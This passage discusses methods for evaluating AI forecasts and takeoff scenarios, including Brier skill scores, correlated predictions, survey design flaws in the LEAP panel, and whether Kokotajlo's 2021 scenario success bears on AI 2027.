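For forecasts stated as probabilities, the Brier score can serve as the error measure. The baseline then predicts the same probability for every question, equal to the overall rate at which the events happened, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Baseline | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
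| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.034 | 0.078 | 0.56 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.076 | 0.25 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.097 | 0.128 | 0.24 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.28 |

The non-specialists predicting nuclear weapons and the specialists predicting borders had almost the same skill. Brier scores alone would make the non-specialists look much better, because the border questions were harder.

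### Many claims with one cause

The five nuclear successes in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* involved only three countries, because the questions about Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both years. Pakistan's tests followed India's in 1998. The 42 questions therefore covered two separate episodes of change, one in 1998 and one in 2006.

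Claims in a takeoff scenario are often connected in the same way. If every pair among n claims has a correlation of ρ, their average contains about as much information as this number of independent claims:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 53 claims have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they are equivalent to about 3.2 independent claims. Adding more claims hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, or about 3.3. Nobody knows the real correlation for AI 2027, but a scenario with dozens of predictions may offer only a handful of independent tests.

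In the 2025 audit of *Situational Awareness*, six of eight quantities were roughly on pace, while revenue and the largest cluster were behind. Investment, chip production and electricity use were on pace for much the same reason: a few large companies were building data centres very quickly. If those companies had stopped building, all three would have fallen short, so they are not three independent results.

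| Group | Quantities | On pace |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and spending | Training compute, largest cluster, investment, chips, electricity | 4 of 5 |
| Algorithms | Efficiency, better use of trained models | 2 of 2 |
| Revenue | Revenue | 0 of 1 |

Counting each quantity equally gives 75%, while counting each group equally gives 60% (the average of 80%, 100% and 0%). The second figure is better if the aim is to test several causes, but it gives one revenue estimate as much weight as five measures of hardware. The same choice arose in grading AI 2027, which made many predictions about computing power.

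The choice of weights sometimes makes little difference. The State of AI Report breaks down most of its older predictions by topic, and the average score is about 60% when each prediction counts equally and 58% when each topic does. An evaluator can calculate both averages and report the range in a few minutes, so that readers don't suspect the weights were chosen to get a particular result.

### Comparing groups of forecasters

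A scenario writer's record is more informative when compared with the records of other people who answered the same questions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that were decided first.

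Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, that nothing would change and that current trends would continue. The median of all their forecasts did much better than the typical individual and perhaps slightly better than "no change", but no better than extrapolating the trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules, but a scenario writer who can't beat a trend line still wouldn't be unusual.

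On AI, the two groups differed considerably. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
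| Average log score | −2.60 | −1.55 |

The experts did better on all four, but this doesn't prove that they understood AI better. On climate technology, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but did worse. They forecast that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. If experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, how accurate they look will depend on whether that field speeds up or stalls.

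Todd found a similar ranking when he compared forecasts of AI over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics. In a late 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

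He also graded his own forecasts fairly harshly. He thinks many of his numbers were too low because he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a number halfway between the slower and faster trends. His ranking has a similar problem, because nearly all the forecasts depended on whether that one trend continued. It did, so the most optimistic groups came out ahead. The tournament's results show the same pattern for an earlier period, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation, but together the forecasts amount to roughly two independent tests.

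A benchmark result can itself be a small sample. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel expected the best AI to solve 33% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems, so the model had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. The experts were evidently too cautious, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

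### When a panel decides which scenario happened

The newer panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). One of its first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Because people may disagree in 2030 about which description fits best, the panel will vote, and the forecasters had to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each.

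The first version of the report presented the answers as probabilities, with an average of 23% for rapid progress. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explained why a predicted share of the vote is something else. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will say so, and if it doesn't, 20% will say so anyway. The expected share is then:

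0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

That is the best answer if the score depends on squared error, as it does here. On the same assumptions about the panel, someone who answers 23% believes that rapid progress has only about a 4% chance. Many participants probably gave their own probability instead, as at least one superforecaster said he did, and nobody can now tell which participants did this.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, raised the different objection that the survey had no option for progress slower than its slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Offering only three scenarios could make readers treat fast progress as the minimum. Murphy replied that participants only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario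 had already happened. The slow scenario no longer looks ambitious on software, since by May 2026 Claude Mythos could complete tasks of just over three hours with 80% reliability and presumably managed longer ones half the time. The objection is stronger for household robots, which the slow scenario also includes.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the vote because it makes the question possible to score. titotal suggested asking people first for their own probability of each scenario, and then for the probability that most of the panel will choose it. Someone evaluating a takeoff scenario could also ask for both, since the first answer shows what people believe and the second is a forecast that a grader can check.

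The Forecasting Research Institute later asked for the probability that a majority of panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A majority is easier to work with than a predicted share, but the majority can still be wrong. A similar question in the 2022 tournament depends on a single judge, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

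LEAP is also a good model for repeating an evaluation. Sarma and colleagues think asking the same people again may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. In spring 2026, a group of 264 experts and superforecasters again rated AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, as they had the previous summer. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Newcomers with different views can't explain the change, because the same people answered both times.

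The date of each forecast matters even within one survey. This one ran from April 20 to May 11 and asked for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8 METR published a result of 3.1 hours, so anyone who answered after that could have known that the year's record had doubled since the survey opened.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

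Most of a takeoff scenario can't be graded for years, so it would help if people who were right about the next year or two were also right about the next twenty. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions with their views on various risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations that were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters disagree about the long run as much as everyone else, so following them doesn't settle the argument. Short-range accuracy could still be a useful guide, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

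Similarly, in the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as people who expected this to happen later. The short-range questions didn't test the belief that divided the two groups. As Epoch AI points out, people can agree that benchmark scores will rise quickly but disagree about what those scores mean for the real world.

The forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders are a better test because the 25 years they covered are over. Error grew with time for both subjects, but 2.5 times as fast for borders. Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. That is some reason to trust long-range forecasts more in fields where expertise already helps in the short run. However, the comparison has only two subjects, and in 1988 only four of the 13 participants were nuclear specialists.

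An expert can watch a country change slowly as it builds a nuclear bomb over 25 years. But in an AI takeoff, the causes that matter most may have had little effect while the forecaster was building a track record.

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario of AI progress. When AI 2027 came out, one reader went back to the earlier scenario and found it surprisingly accurate. Kokotajlo had predicted models that reason, elaborate systems that combine several models, heavy investment in products that didn't quite work, and long arguments about whether AI really understands anything.

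Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic thought the scenario seemed about right when he wrote it. Its skill was therefore very high relative to public expectations in 2021, but probably much lower relative to what those insiders expected. Kokotajlo doesn't see this as an objection, because he thinks forecasters do unusually well mainly by noticing what matters before most people do, and that simple extrapolation is enough after that.

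People may also remember only the scenario that turned out best. If 50 people write scenarios and each has a 5% chance of looking this good by luck, the chance that at least one does is 92%. Few people wrote anything so detailed about AI in 2021, so luck is a less likely explanation, but the evidence is still one scenario and one reader's list of its successes.

Kokotajlo doesn't think the record carries over automatically. He said AI 2027 felt more speculative to him than *What 2026 Looks Like* had, because its subject is "inherently more difficult to predict". The earlier scenario extended fairly ordinary trends and worked out their effects on society. AI 2027 does the same for about two years, and then the takeoff begins. So far, graders have been able to check only those first two years. Kokotajlo said it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as his 2021 scenario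 did in 2025.
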